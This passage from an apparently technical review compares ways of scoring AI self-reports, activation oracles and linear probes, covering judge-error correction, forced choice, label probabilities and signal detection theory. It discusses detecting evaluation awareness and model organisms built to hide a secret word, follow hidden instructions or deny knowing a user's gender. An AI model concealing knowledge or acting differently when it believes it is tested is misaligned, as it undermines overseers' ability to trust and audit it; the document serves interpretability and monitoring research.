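The detection rate also depends on how researchers count incoherent answers. Macar and colleagues count them as NO, whereas Lederman and Mahowald exclude them. Suppose that 100 injected trials produce 40 garbled answers, 30 claims of detection and 30 denials. The detection rate is 30% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Lederman and Mahowald included settings in which as few as 5% of answers were coherent, so some of their rates may describe a small and unusual part of the trials. A probe returns a score for garbled runs too, so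 researchers who drop those runs for the self-report should also drop them for the probe.

### Grades, pairs and averages

A judge can return a grade instead of a yes or no, like the 0–3 and 0–100 scores for evaluation awareness described earlier. Each boundary between grades is a possible threshold, so grades give several points on the ROC curve, much as probe scores do, rather than the single point a yes or no gives.

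Pairwise judging needs no threshold. The judge could read one answer from an injected trial and one from a control trial and pick the one that shows more sign of detection. If the pairs are random, the share of correct choices, with ties counted as half, matches the definition of AUROC. Martorell and Bianchi used pairs in a similar way to check whether steering had made replies sound happier. But the judge never marks a single answer as a yes, so pairwise results don't provide an FPR and are little help in predicting how a monitor would perform on one conversation at a time.

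Researchers can also get a graded score from a yes/no judge by sampling several answers to the same question and taking the share that the judge codes as yes. This gives the self-report an advantage in a comparison, because an average of ten answers varies less by chance than one answer. It also requires generating and judging ten times as much text.

### Answers too vague to be wrong

These methods assume that an answer contains a definite claim. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) found that answers from the oracles released by Karvonen and colleagues often contain none. They took activations from Qwen3-32B while it reasoned through mathematics, physics and logic problems, and asked an oracle questions such as whether the model was uncertain and, if so, about what. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would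 fit most mathematics problems. Across 77 probed positions in 33 pieces of reasoning, their judge, Claude Opus, classified 49.4% of the responses as vague or generic.

A rubric that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" doesn't specify how the judge should score vague answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are specific and right, 30 are specific and wrong, and 50 are vague. Accuracy is 20% if vague answers count as incorrect, 70% if they count as correct because nothing in them is false, and 40% if the researcher drops them. Lederman and Mahowald gave their judge a separate category for vague answers. If an answer claims a detection but names nothing definite, the judge counts it as a detection and codes the identification as "vague" rather than "wrong".

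Asking for more detail doesn't solve the problem. Jakkli and colleagues report that their oracles then confidently made up details. When Qwen was working out how many ice cubes would remain in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle mentioned the letters in "BANANA".

Specific and correct answers can mislead too. The oracles spent much of their training predicting the words before or after an activation, so they are good at reconstructing nearby text, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. If the model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered the phrase without detecting any uncertainty.

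To account for this, they scored answers on specificity, correctness and invertibility, meaning how easily someone could guess the answer from the text at the probed position. They took 2,300 points where Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning and asked the oracle why. About 230 answers were specific and correct. They then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 100, or roughly 5% of the total.

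They also edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that Qwen would change course for a different reason, but kept the words at the probed position the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight cases, each time by repeating a keyword from just before that position. It did not change in five cases, and it changed to something wrong in two.

In another test, they used logic and mathematics problems with and without a necessary piece of information. They inserted the same neutral phrases into the reasoning for both versions and gave the oracle the activations for those phrases. It answered that information was missing for 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones, and its answers for the two versions matched in 53 of 54 pairs. This suggests that the oracle relied mostly on the words, although the activations for these phrases may not contain information about whether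 a problem is complete.

An oracle may answer without using the activations. When Jakkli and colleagues studied topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers were comparable or better without them. The oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen model that had already learned the censored facts. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that every evaluation of oracles include a run without activations and tasks on which text inversion cannot help. Singh and colleagues' input-only baseline serves the same purpose for self-reports. A judge cannot replace these checks because it assesses only whether the answer is right.

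Jakkli and colleagues directly compared the oracle with a probe once, on 20 prompts, half of which contained a hint that led Qwen to side with the user. The oracle distinguished the two kinds of response with an AUROC of 0.60, and a probe on the same activations reached 0.77. The probe's figure is probably too high, since they tested it on its training examples.

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests for oracles that scores vagueness and hallucination separately. To score vagueness, a judge grades whether the oracle commits to a precise answer that could turn out to be false. To score hallucination, the judge compares the answer with the text that produced the activations and looks for specific details the text does not support. An oracle could get a good hallucination score by giving only safe generalities, so neither score means much alone. Further tests count answers about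 the wrong subject, such as hens instead of ice cubes, and check whether answers differ when identical words come from different contexts. Bauer and colleagues modestly improved both scores with new training data. However, they warn that language models are poor at recognising vagueness and advise researchers to read the outputs themselves.

Repeated sampling partly guards against invented answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item from an oracle whose ordinary accuracy was 46.6%. When they kept only the items on which at least 80% of the answers agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but this left only 19.4% of the items.

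### How judge errors change a rate

Even with a good rubric, a judge miscodes some answers. For a yes/no code, researchers measure these errors using sensitivity, the share of answers deserving a yes that the judge codes as yes, and specificity, the share of answers deserving a no that it codes as no. They estimate both by having people label a sample of answers, known as a calibration set, and comparing the judge's codes with the human labels.

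Let r be the true rate, here the share of answers that really claim a detection. The judge says yes to a share r × sensitivity of all answers correctly, and to a share (1 − r) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. Adding these gives the observed rate:

observed = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain r gives:

observed = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

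Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for judge models.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 5% of control answers as detections even if the model never raises a false alarm, so the FPR appears to be 5% when it is actually zero. If the model claims a detection on 30% of injected trials, the observed rate is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305. The correction gives (0.305 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.30, which is the true rate.

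| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 30.5% |
| 60% | 56.0% |
| 90% | 81.5% |

This judge's two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is one third, so it overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones. That is why the measured TPR is close to its true value of 30%, while the measured FPR is five points too high. The judge multiplies any gap between the TPR and the FPR by 0.85, so the gap here shrinks from 30 points to 25.5, and the AUROC of the yes/no report falls from 0.65 to about 0.63.

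A probe produces its score without a judge, so judge errors don't affect its measured performance when the experimenter sets the true labels, as in concept injection. If a judge sets the labels, for example by deciding which responses show awareness of a test, its errors affect the probe's measured performance too.

The correction adjusts only for coding errors. It estimates how often the model claimed a detection, but cannot show whether those claims were based on anything inside the model.

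Macar and colleagues name systematic judge bias as a possible limitation of their results. Their FPR of 0% offers some reassurance. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would have marked about 5% of control answers as detections, so this judge's specificity on those answers must have been close to 1. But the FPR doesn't measure sensitivity. If the judge missed a tenth of the real claims, the true detection rate would be about 42% rather than 38%. Specificity could also be lower on injected trials, where the answers are stranger. In one answer the paper quotes, with "mirrors" injected, the model denied detecting a thought and then brought up the limits of self-perception.

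### How certain is a corrected rate?

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so they add uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of judged answers, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of calibration answers that people labelled yes and no, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

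The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of r. Lee and colleagues also make minor adjustments for small samples. With the judge from the example, 500 answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the corrected detection rate is 30% plus or minus 6.3 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 30.5% plus or minus 4.0 points. Even with an unlimited number of judged answers, uncertainty from the calibration set would leave a margin of 4.1 points.

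Low false-positive rates are especially hard to establish. Even if the true rate is zero, researchers who judge 500 control answers with the same calibration set can't rule out a rate of up to about 5.5%. With 1,000 calibration answers labelled no, that limit falls to about 2.8%. When the true rate is near zero, nearly all the calibration effort should go into answers whose correct label is no. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

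The correction still works when the calibration set and the main experiment have different shares of yes answers, as long as the judge's error rate for each kind of answer is the same in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when those rates differ. He measures a judge's quality by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any error in the calibration.

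Fiedler compared two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one case, using the same calibration for both models made the better model appear worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. In simulations, a shared calibration could give a larger error than leaving the judge's rates uncorrected.

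The same risk arises when researchers use one judge for self-reports and oracle answers. Suppose both methods have a true rate of 30% and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.95 on the self-reports and 0.80 on the oracle's vaguer answers. The oracle's observed rate is then 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41. Correcting it with the sensitivity and specificity measured on self-reports gives 42%, so the oracle seems 12 points better even though the true rates are equal.

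Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model in a comparison and reporting the difference with its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models should not share a calibration. Even an interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe. He also tested PPI++, a method that uses labelled answers from each model:

estimate = rate in the human labels + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

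The weight λ controls how much the judge contributes, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, this estimate remained reliable with weak judges, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should. This method needs a new set of human labels for each model.

### Grading an investigator's conclusion

Some tools produce output that a judge can't grade one answer at a time, such as a list of words or pages of slightly odd text. Researchers can instead give the output to an investigator, a language model that isn't told what the tool is supposed to find, and ask it for a hypothesis. A separate judge, which is given the right answer, then grades only the hypothesis.

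Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used this design on 61 small model organisms. Each had one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For activation oracles, the investigator used an oracle's answers about activations on prompts unrelated to the quirk, and the researchers reported how often the investigator identified the quirk. For activation steering, the investigator compared text the model wrote with and without an added vector, and the judge graded the investigator's hypothesis from 1 to 5.

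Two other tools, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate activations into vocabulary words. For these, Szablewski and colleagues measured how much probability the lens gave to words related to the quirk, without using the investigator. The four tools' raw scores are therefore on different scales and can't be used to rank the tools against each other. A common scale would require the same investigator and the same grading for every tool.

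The final grade also depends on both the tool and the investigator. A capable investigator may identify a theme that runs through many vague answers, or ignore an invented detail that appears only once. It may also guess the quirk without the tool. To check for this, Szablewski and colleagues gave the investigator ordinary outputs from the models. It scored close to the minimum for most models, so its successes with a tool's output depended largely on the tool. It did moderately well on some of the submarine models, and the researchers excluded these from their main results.

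To find out how high a score could be by chance, they also graded the output for one quirk as if the model had a different one. For oracles, these scores were very low. This check is useful for detecting vague answers in general, because an answer that fits every case will also score well when the judge compares it with the wrong one.

The organism can affect the grade as much as the tool does. Szablewski and colleagues trained other models on the outputs of the original organisms. These models showed the same quirks about as often as the originals. With oracles, the investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time for the original organisms and 16.3% of the time for the models trained on their outputs.

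An investigator could also receive a probe's score, along with the range of scores on ordinary text. But a probe for one property can only test a hypothesis that the researcher already had when training it, whereas an oracle's answers or a page of steered text can suggest a hypothesis that nobody had considered. Tools with open-ended output therefore have an advantage over probes when the investigator must discover an unknown quirk, but not when the task is to check whether a known quirk is present.

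## What do fixed answer options and token probabilities change?

Researchers can often get a number from a language model without a judge. If the right answer is a single word, a program can search the text for it. A researcher who has the model's weights can also compute the probability the model gave to any answer, including answers it didn't write. But some of these methods need a list of possible answers, and supplying one changes the task.

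In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five such methods on activation oracles using the Taboo game, in which the oracle has to name a model's secret word. On each trial, they gave the model a prompt such as "Hint me", saved its activations at the last ten tokens, and passed these to the oracle with a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?". Each method had to produce an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

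### Five ways to get a number

The simplest method uses the probability of the answer that the oracle writes. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and here the oracle always wrote the most likely one. The confidence is the product of the probabilities of the tokens x₁ to xₙ that make up the answer word, each calculated from all the text before it:

confidence = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ)

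If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the confidence is their product, 0.54. This can be too low because it counts only one way of writing the answer, while the oracle may split its probability among "moon", "Moon" and "The word is moon".

Agreement over repeated samples gets around this problem. Torrielli's team sampled 20 answers to the same question, reduced each to one word, and found the most common:

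confidence = number of samples that give the most common answer / number of samples

If 13 of the 20 answers name "moon", the confidence is 0.65, however the oracle phrased them.

A researcher can also just ask. After the oracle had answered, the team sent a second message, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?", and divided the number n that it wrote by 100:

confidence = n / 100

Fixed-label scoring asks the same question but tells the oracle to reply with "very low", "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". The oracle doesn't write this reply. Instead, the researcher puts each label in the place of the reply and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get q(label). Dividing by the total for all five labels gives probabilities that add up to 1:

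P(label) = q(label) / [q(very low) + q(low) + q(medium) + q(high) + q(very high)]

The researcher can then use P(very high) as the confidence, or add P(high) to it, or take a weighted average:

confidence = 0.1 · P(very low) + 0.3 · P(low) + 0.5 · P(medium) + 0.7 · P(high) + 0.9 · P(very high)

Forced choice applies the same calculation to the answer itself. The researcher puts each of the 20 candidate words in the place of the answer, calculates q for each, and divides by the total:

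P(w) = q(w) / [q(w₁) + q(w₂) + … + q(w₂₀)]

The candidate with the highest P(w) becomes the answer, and its P(w) becomes the confidence.

### Results for 20 secret words

Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles. Karvonen and colleagues had released two, for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and other developers had trained one for Gemma-3-27B with the same recipe. Torrielli's team trained the fourth, for Qwen3.6-27B. Each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle, from 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question.

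They took the first of the 20 candidate words to appear in the output as the answer, and counted an output with none of these words as wrong. Even the free-text scores therefore relied on the list, although the oracle had not been given it.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 0.414 | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.433 |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 0.646 | 0.533 | 0.590 | 0.550 |
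| AUROC, answer-token probability | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
| AUROC, agreement (temperature 1) | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| AUROC, written number | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| AUROC, P(very high) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.813 |
| AUROC, forced choice | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |

The positive cases for this AUROC are the oracle's correct answers and the negative cases are its wrong ones, so it measures something different from the AUROC of a lie detector or an injection detector. A high value doesn't mean that the oracle can tell a model with a secret from a model without one.

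Forced choice had the highest AUROC on every oracle, and the written number had the lowest. With forced choice, at least 90% of the answers in the more confident half were correct. The ranking by calibration (how closely confidence matches the share of correct answers) was less uniform.

The table's rows for answer-token probability, the written number and the label probabilities are easier to compare with each other than with forced choice. All three score confidence in essentially the same free-text answers, so differences between them come from the confidence scores alone. Forced choice uses a separate set of answers, more of which are correct, so its AUROC is calculated over different right and wrong answers.

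The 6,000 answers are also not independent, because all 300 for each word concern the same model under study. Words varied in difficulty. On Qwen3-8B, the most common of the 20 sampled answers was correct 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock". To check whether a few words had determined the ranking, the team redrew the set of words at random 1,000 times. Forced choice had a higher AUROC than both answer-token probability and agreement in every redraw, on every oracle. When the team also redrew the prompts and questions, forced choice still had the highest AUROC in at least 98% of cases. The ranking is therefore reliable for this task, but it may not hold for longer answers or for oracles trained differently.

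### Surface form competition

Depending on the oracle, 98% to 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. The oracle often copied a generic word such as "secret" from the question. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to surface form competition, a term from Holtzman and colleagues (2021). A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so every acceptable string takes some probability away from the others, and a generic word can end up more probable than the specific word the researcher wants.

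Suppose an oracle has some information pointing to "moon" and gives the following probabilities to different answers.

| Possible answer | Probability in free text | Probability in forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| secret | 0.40 | not on the list |
| password | 0.15 | not on the list |
| yes | 0.10 | not on the list |
| moon | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| snow | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| the other 18 candidates together | 0.02 | 0.17 |
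| all other strings | 0.23 | not on the list |

In free text, the oracle writes "secret" and scores 0. If we sampled 20 answers, "secret" would probably still be the most common, and there is a 19% chance (0.92²⁰) that none would name "moon". Forced choice uses only the 0.12 probability that the oracle gave to the candidates. "Moon" has two thirds of that, so it becomes the answer with a confidence of 0.67.

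Free-text answers can underestimate what an oracle has extracted from the activations. Forced choice found the secret word in 32% to 48% of the cases where the free-text answer had named no candidate. In 44% to 64% of all cases, none of the 20 sampled answers named the secret word, and forced choice still found it in 23% to 30% of those.

### Does the list give the answer away?

Random guessing explains only a small part of the accuracy gained by giving models a list of candidates. A random guess from 20 words would be correct 5% of the time, while a guess with no list would hardly ever be correct. If an oracle replaced every wrong free-text answer with a random word from the list, accuracy on Qwen3-8B would rise from 0.414 to 0.443, but forced choice reached 0.646. On Gemma-3-27B, where forced choice gained the least, the same replacement would raise accuracy from 0.433 to 0.461, but forced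 choice reached 0.550.

The oracle can't work out the answer from the list either. The researcher puts each candidate in the answer's position in turn and scores it, using the same 20 words whichever one is the secret. Without the injected activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 secrets, so it would pick the same word each time and be right once in 20. Any accuracy above 5% must therefore come from the activations.

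The list does supply important information, because the answer is always on it. Every model in the experiment had one of the 20 secrets, so the researcher never had to decide whether a model had a secret. Forced choice would also return a word for a model without one, because the candidates' probabilities are divided by their total and so always add up to 1. In the example above, deleting "moon" from the list would make "snow" the answer with a confidence of 0.50, although the oracle had given it a probability of only 0.02. These results therefore provide no false-positive rate. To measure one, a researcher would need to test models without a secret and either add an option such as "none of these" or set a minimum for the candidates' total probability before division.

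The choice of candidates also affects how hard the task is. Most of the 20 words, such as "salt", "chair" and "flag", are barely related, so an oracle that had extracted only a vague theme could still choose correctly. It would probably do worse on a list of near-synonyms.

### Why label probabilities work better than a written number

The written confidence number did not help separate correct answers from wrong ones on any oracle. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" for nearly every sample, so nearly all pairs of correct and wrong answers tied and the AUROC was 0.500. On Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC was 0.404, below chance, because the oracle stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong.

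The five labels gave a useful score on all four oracles, although the question was nearly the same. Offering labels instead of numbers can't explain this by itself, because "very high" was the most likely label on almost every sample. If the oracles had had to write their labels, the answers would have been as uninformative as the numbers.

The useful information is in the probabilities of the other labels. Suppose P(very high) is 0.85 for one answer and 0.55 for another. The oracle would write "very high" both times, but the probabilities still rank the first answer above the second. Using the weighted average of all five labels instead of P(very high) gave a slightly higher AUROC for every oracle (0.671 to 0.821).

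Torrielli and colleagues attribute the poor result for the written number to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right. Training a model to follow instructions seems to strengthen this tendency. The training makes the same answer the most likely one on almost every question, but that answer's probability still varies from question to question.

By the same reasoning, the probabilities of the digits might carry more information than the number the oracle writes. Martorell and Bianchi calculated their 0-to-9 ratings from such probabilities, but the oracle study did not test digit probabilities for confidence. Its comparison shows that label probabilities are better than a written number, but not that labels are better than numbers when researchers score both the same way.

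### When repeated samples never match

Agreement is informative only if the sampled answers match on some questions and differ on others. At a very low temperature, the model repeats its most likely answer almost every time, so agreement is high whether or not the answer is correct. On Gemma-2-9B, agreement had an AUROC of 0.617 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.748 at 1.5. The number of samples mattered less. On Qwen3-8B at temperature 1, 10 samples gave an AUROC of 0.835 and 20 gave 0.829.

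Torrielli and colleagues also measured agreement another way, by varying the strength of the injected activations over five levels and checking how often the answer stayed the same. This method did no better than ordinary sampling, with an AUROC of 0.682 to 0.763 on three oracles and 0.495 on Gemma-2-9B.

The opposite problem arises with longer answers, which almost never match word for word. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared agreement with linear probes as ways of detecting false answers. The experiment used three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of 400 items. Each item consisted of a prompt and a true or false answer supplied by a benchmark. To measure agreement, Aiersilan sampled five completions of each prompt and found the largest group of identical ones:

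hallucination score = 1 − (size of the largest group / 5)

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are three different strings, so the formula counts them as disagreement. If all five completions differ, the largest group has one member and the score is 0.8. When this happens on nearly every item, nearly every pair of items has tied scores. The AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.505 in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations and 0.467 in the other. The linear probes reached 0.904 to 1.000.

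Matching by meaning would not have solved the problem. Aiersilan also measured the completions' similarity with sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text), and the AUROC was still only 0.425 to 0.541. The main cause was the design of the test. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is" could be paired with "Paris" in one item and "Berlin" in another. The completions come from the prompt alone, so they are just as likely to agree for the false item as for the true one. The probe, however, used activations from the end of the supplied answer.

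Agreement measured how consistently the model would complete the prompt, while the labels described an answer someone else had written. Aiersilan therefore does not conclude that sampling is a weak method in general, and expects it to do better when the researcher checks an answer the model wrote. Counting how many completions agree with the supplied answer would also solve the problem, because "Paris" and "Berlin" would then get different scores.

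The secret-word experiment avoided both problems. The team reduced each sample to a single word, so samples could match, and the confidence described the oracle's own answer.

The probe's lead in the hallucination experiment may also be slightly inflated, because each probe's reported AUROC comes from the best of about 30 layers and each test set had only about 80 items. Choosing the best of many noisy results favours the probe, but this could explain only a small part of such a wide gap.

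### How oracle answers have been scored against other methods

Karvonen and colleagues scored oracles' answers against other ways of reading a model before anyone had compared these confidence methods on oracles. They used a different scoring rule for each task.

In the Taboo game, the oracle's answer counted as correct if it was the secret word. Another task used models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. For this task, the oracle was asked to answer only "Male" or "Female". It still wrote its answer, but a guess had an even chance of being right.

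A third task used a Llama model that followed a hidden instruction in its prompt. The existing scoring rubric was designed for phrases of a few words, but the oracle tended to answer in full sentences, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 extract the phrase before scoring. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best other method that used the model's internals.

The other methods' scores on all three tasks came from earlier work by Cywiński and colleagues (2025). For the oracle, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions per task and chose between them using separate validation prompts. The results are broadly comparable because the tasks and targets were the same. But the extraction step was new and applied only to the oracle, so the oracle's seven-point lead on the third task is weaker evidence than its lead of 21% to 4% on Taboo.

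They achieved a closer match when looking for the effects of harmful training, such as training on bad medical advice. They gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, then passed ten of its descriptions to an investigator based on GPT-5, which could also question both versions of the model. GPT-5 mini graded the investigator's conclusion from 1 to 5. They gave the main rival method's output to the same kind of investigator and used the same rubric, and both methods averaged about 2. The rubric left little room for the methods to differ, because a 2 meant that the investigator had identified the topic of the training, and most of the models did not show the broader misbehaviour needed for a higher grade.

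In another test, PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people. They then took activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name and gave them to the oracle. Some questions were open, such as what the person's favourite food was, and the researchers searched the answer for the right word, accepting alternatives such as "hockey" for "ice hockey". Others were yes/no questions, split equally between yes and no answers. The oracles for open-weight models answered about 14% of the open questions correctly. They scored higher on the yes/no questions, but guessing would get half of those right.

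The researchers could not train a linear probe for comparison, because often only three to five of the invented people shared a given attribute. Li and colleagues (2025) had found that probes reached only 25% on a related dataset with enough examples. Without a probe on the same data, it is hard to tell whether the 14% reflects a weak oracle or activations that lack the information.

PersonaQA also shows that fixed options don't always reveal more knowledge. When asked directly, the models that had learned the facts answered more than 80% of the open questions correctly but only about 55% of the yes/no questions, barely above chance. Only the open questions matched their training format. A poor score on fixed-choice questions may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format rather than missing knowledge.

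### Which probe is a fair comparison?

Each answer format gives the method different help, so the matching probe differs too.

| Format | What the researcher must have | Chance level | Matching probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A way to recognise a right answer | Near 0% accuracy | None; compare the conclusions an investigator draws from each tool |
| Any of the confidence scores for a free-text answer | Some answers known to be right or wrong, to test the score | AUROC of 0.5 | A probe trained to predict whether the same answers are correct |
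| Yes/no or two named options | One hypothesis about a property | 50% accuracy with equal classes | A probe for that property |
| Forced choice among n answers | A list that contains the right answer | 1/n accuracy with equal classes | A probe with the same n classes |

A probe for 20 words would have a direction v and a constant b for each word. It would turn the resulting scores into probabilities in the same way as forced choice:

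P(w) = exp(v_w · h + b_w) / Σ exp(v_u · h + b_u)

The sum runs over all 20 words u. Torrielli and colleagues compared different ways of reading an oracle but did not train such a probe. Because there was only one model per secret word, a probe trained and tested on the same 20 models could learn to recognise each model by some trace of its training other than the secret word. A fair test would require training at least two models for each word and keeping one of them to test the probe.

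Forced choice and probes both require a hypothesis. To test it, the oracle needs only the candidate words, whereas the probe needs activations from models already known to hide them. If a probe does better than an oracle, it may do so because of these labelled examples. Bauer and colleagues tested whether giving oracles extra training on specific tasks would close the gap, but the oracles still did no better than simple linear probes.

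Labels can also improve the oracle's results. For three of their four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues used accuracy on the secret-word task to choose the depth from which to take activations. This choice made a large difference on Qwen3.6-27B, where accuracy was only 6% at half depth. An auditor with no known secrets to test on could not have chosen the depth this way. If the researcher tunes the probe's layer on labelled data, they should also tune the oracle's depth on labelled data, and compute the final scores on different data.

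The two methods should also receive the same activations. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received the final token's activation and 2.10 when it received those of the last 50 tokens. Comparing the second score with that of a probe on one token would mix the effect of the method with the effect of the extra input.

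Even when an oracle and a linear probe receive the same inputs, they differ in what they can infer from them. Anthropic points out that an oracle might combine several clues into a conclusion that the model under study never reached. For example, the model might have noticed several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and the oracle might draw that conclusion itself. A linear probe is less able to do this. If the researcher wants to know what the model has concluded, rather than what someone could infer from its activations, a higher score does not make the oracle the better method.

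Evaluation awareness provides a simple case for a matched comparison, since there are only two options. Donnelly and colleagues asked their oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", in some versions adding an instruction to answer with one of those words. They then took the difference between the oracle's raw scores z for the two words. Because a model may favour whichever option comes last, they asked the question in both orders and averaged:

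score = ½ · [(z_evaluation − z_deployment) in one order + (z_evaluation − z_deployment) in the other]

If the difference is −0.6 when "deployment" comes last and 1.4 when "evaluation" comes last, the average is 0.4. A fixed preference of 1.0 for the last option would produce these two numbers, and averaging removes it. This gives one number per item, which a researcher can rank alongside a linear probe's score for the same distinction without needing a judge or a threshold.

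Confidence scores can be compared with a probe that predicts whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues (2026), cited by Torrielli and colleagues, trained such a probe on the activations of ordinary language models. The probe predicted correctness, but the models' written confidence gave almost no information about it. The oracle results suggest that such a comparison should also include label probabilities, because using the written number alone will underestimate what the model can report about its own reliability.

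An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates or labelled examples, so they must start from free text. Answer-token probability and agreement can help the auditor decide which answers to check by hand first, since both had an AUROC of at least 0.666 on every oracle at temperature 1. The auditor could also collect the words that appear in many sampled answers and test them with forced choice on new prompts, but the secret may not be among them. On Gemma-2-9B, the most common sampled answer was never correct in 300 attempts for either "wave" or "song".

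## How is detection separated from a tendency to say yes?

A model that answers "yes" on every trial is scored as detecting every injection. Ferrara found nearly this pattern when he altered the activations of open-weight models and asked whether anything in their computation had changed. Mistral-7B-Instruct reported a change on 94.9% of the altered runs, but also on 89.5% of the sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reported no change on any run of either kind. We therefore learn almost nothing from either model's answers about which runs he altered.

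Experimenters compare the yes-rate on injected trials (the true positive rate, TPR) with the yes-rate on control trials (the false positive rate, FPR). The simplest comparison is the difference, TPR − FPR, which is about 0.05 for Mistral and 0 for Qwen. For yes/no reports, this difference ranks models in the same order as balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

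TPR − FPR still depends partly on how readily a model says yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates this tendency from sensitivity. It assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows a normal distribution on control trials and another one, with the same width but a higher mean, on injected trials. The measure d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

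d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, so a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16 give a d′ of about 2.

The table follows one observer, with a d′ of 1, through four thresholds.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Strict | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
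| Neutral | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

The difference between the rates almost triples from the first row to the third, although the observer is equally sensitive in both. The share of correct answers has the same weakness. *Visual processing*, a study of human vision, explains that people who won't report a faint stimulus score lower than people who are willing to guess. That study uses a related measure, d_a, which doesn't assume that the two distributions are equally wide. Checking whether they are requires graded answers, because a single TPR and FPR aren't enough.

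If a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. The usual solution is to replace 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials of that kind. This limits d′, so a perfect record gives 3.29 with 10 trials of each kind and 5.15 with 100.

The replacement also makes d′ depend on N when a model gives no false alarms. A TPR of 20% with no false alarms in 100 control trials gives a d′ of 1.73, which would rise to 2.45 with no false alarms in 1,000 control trials.

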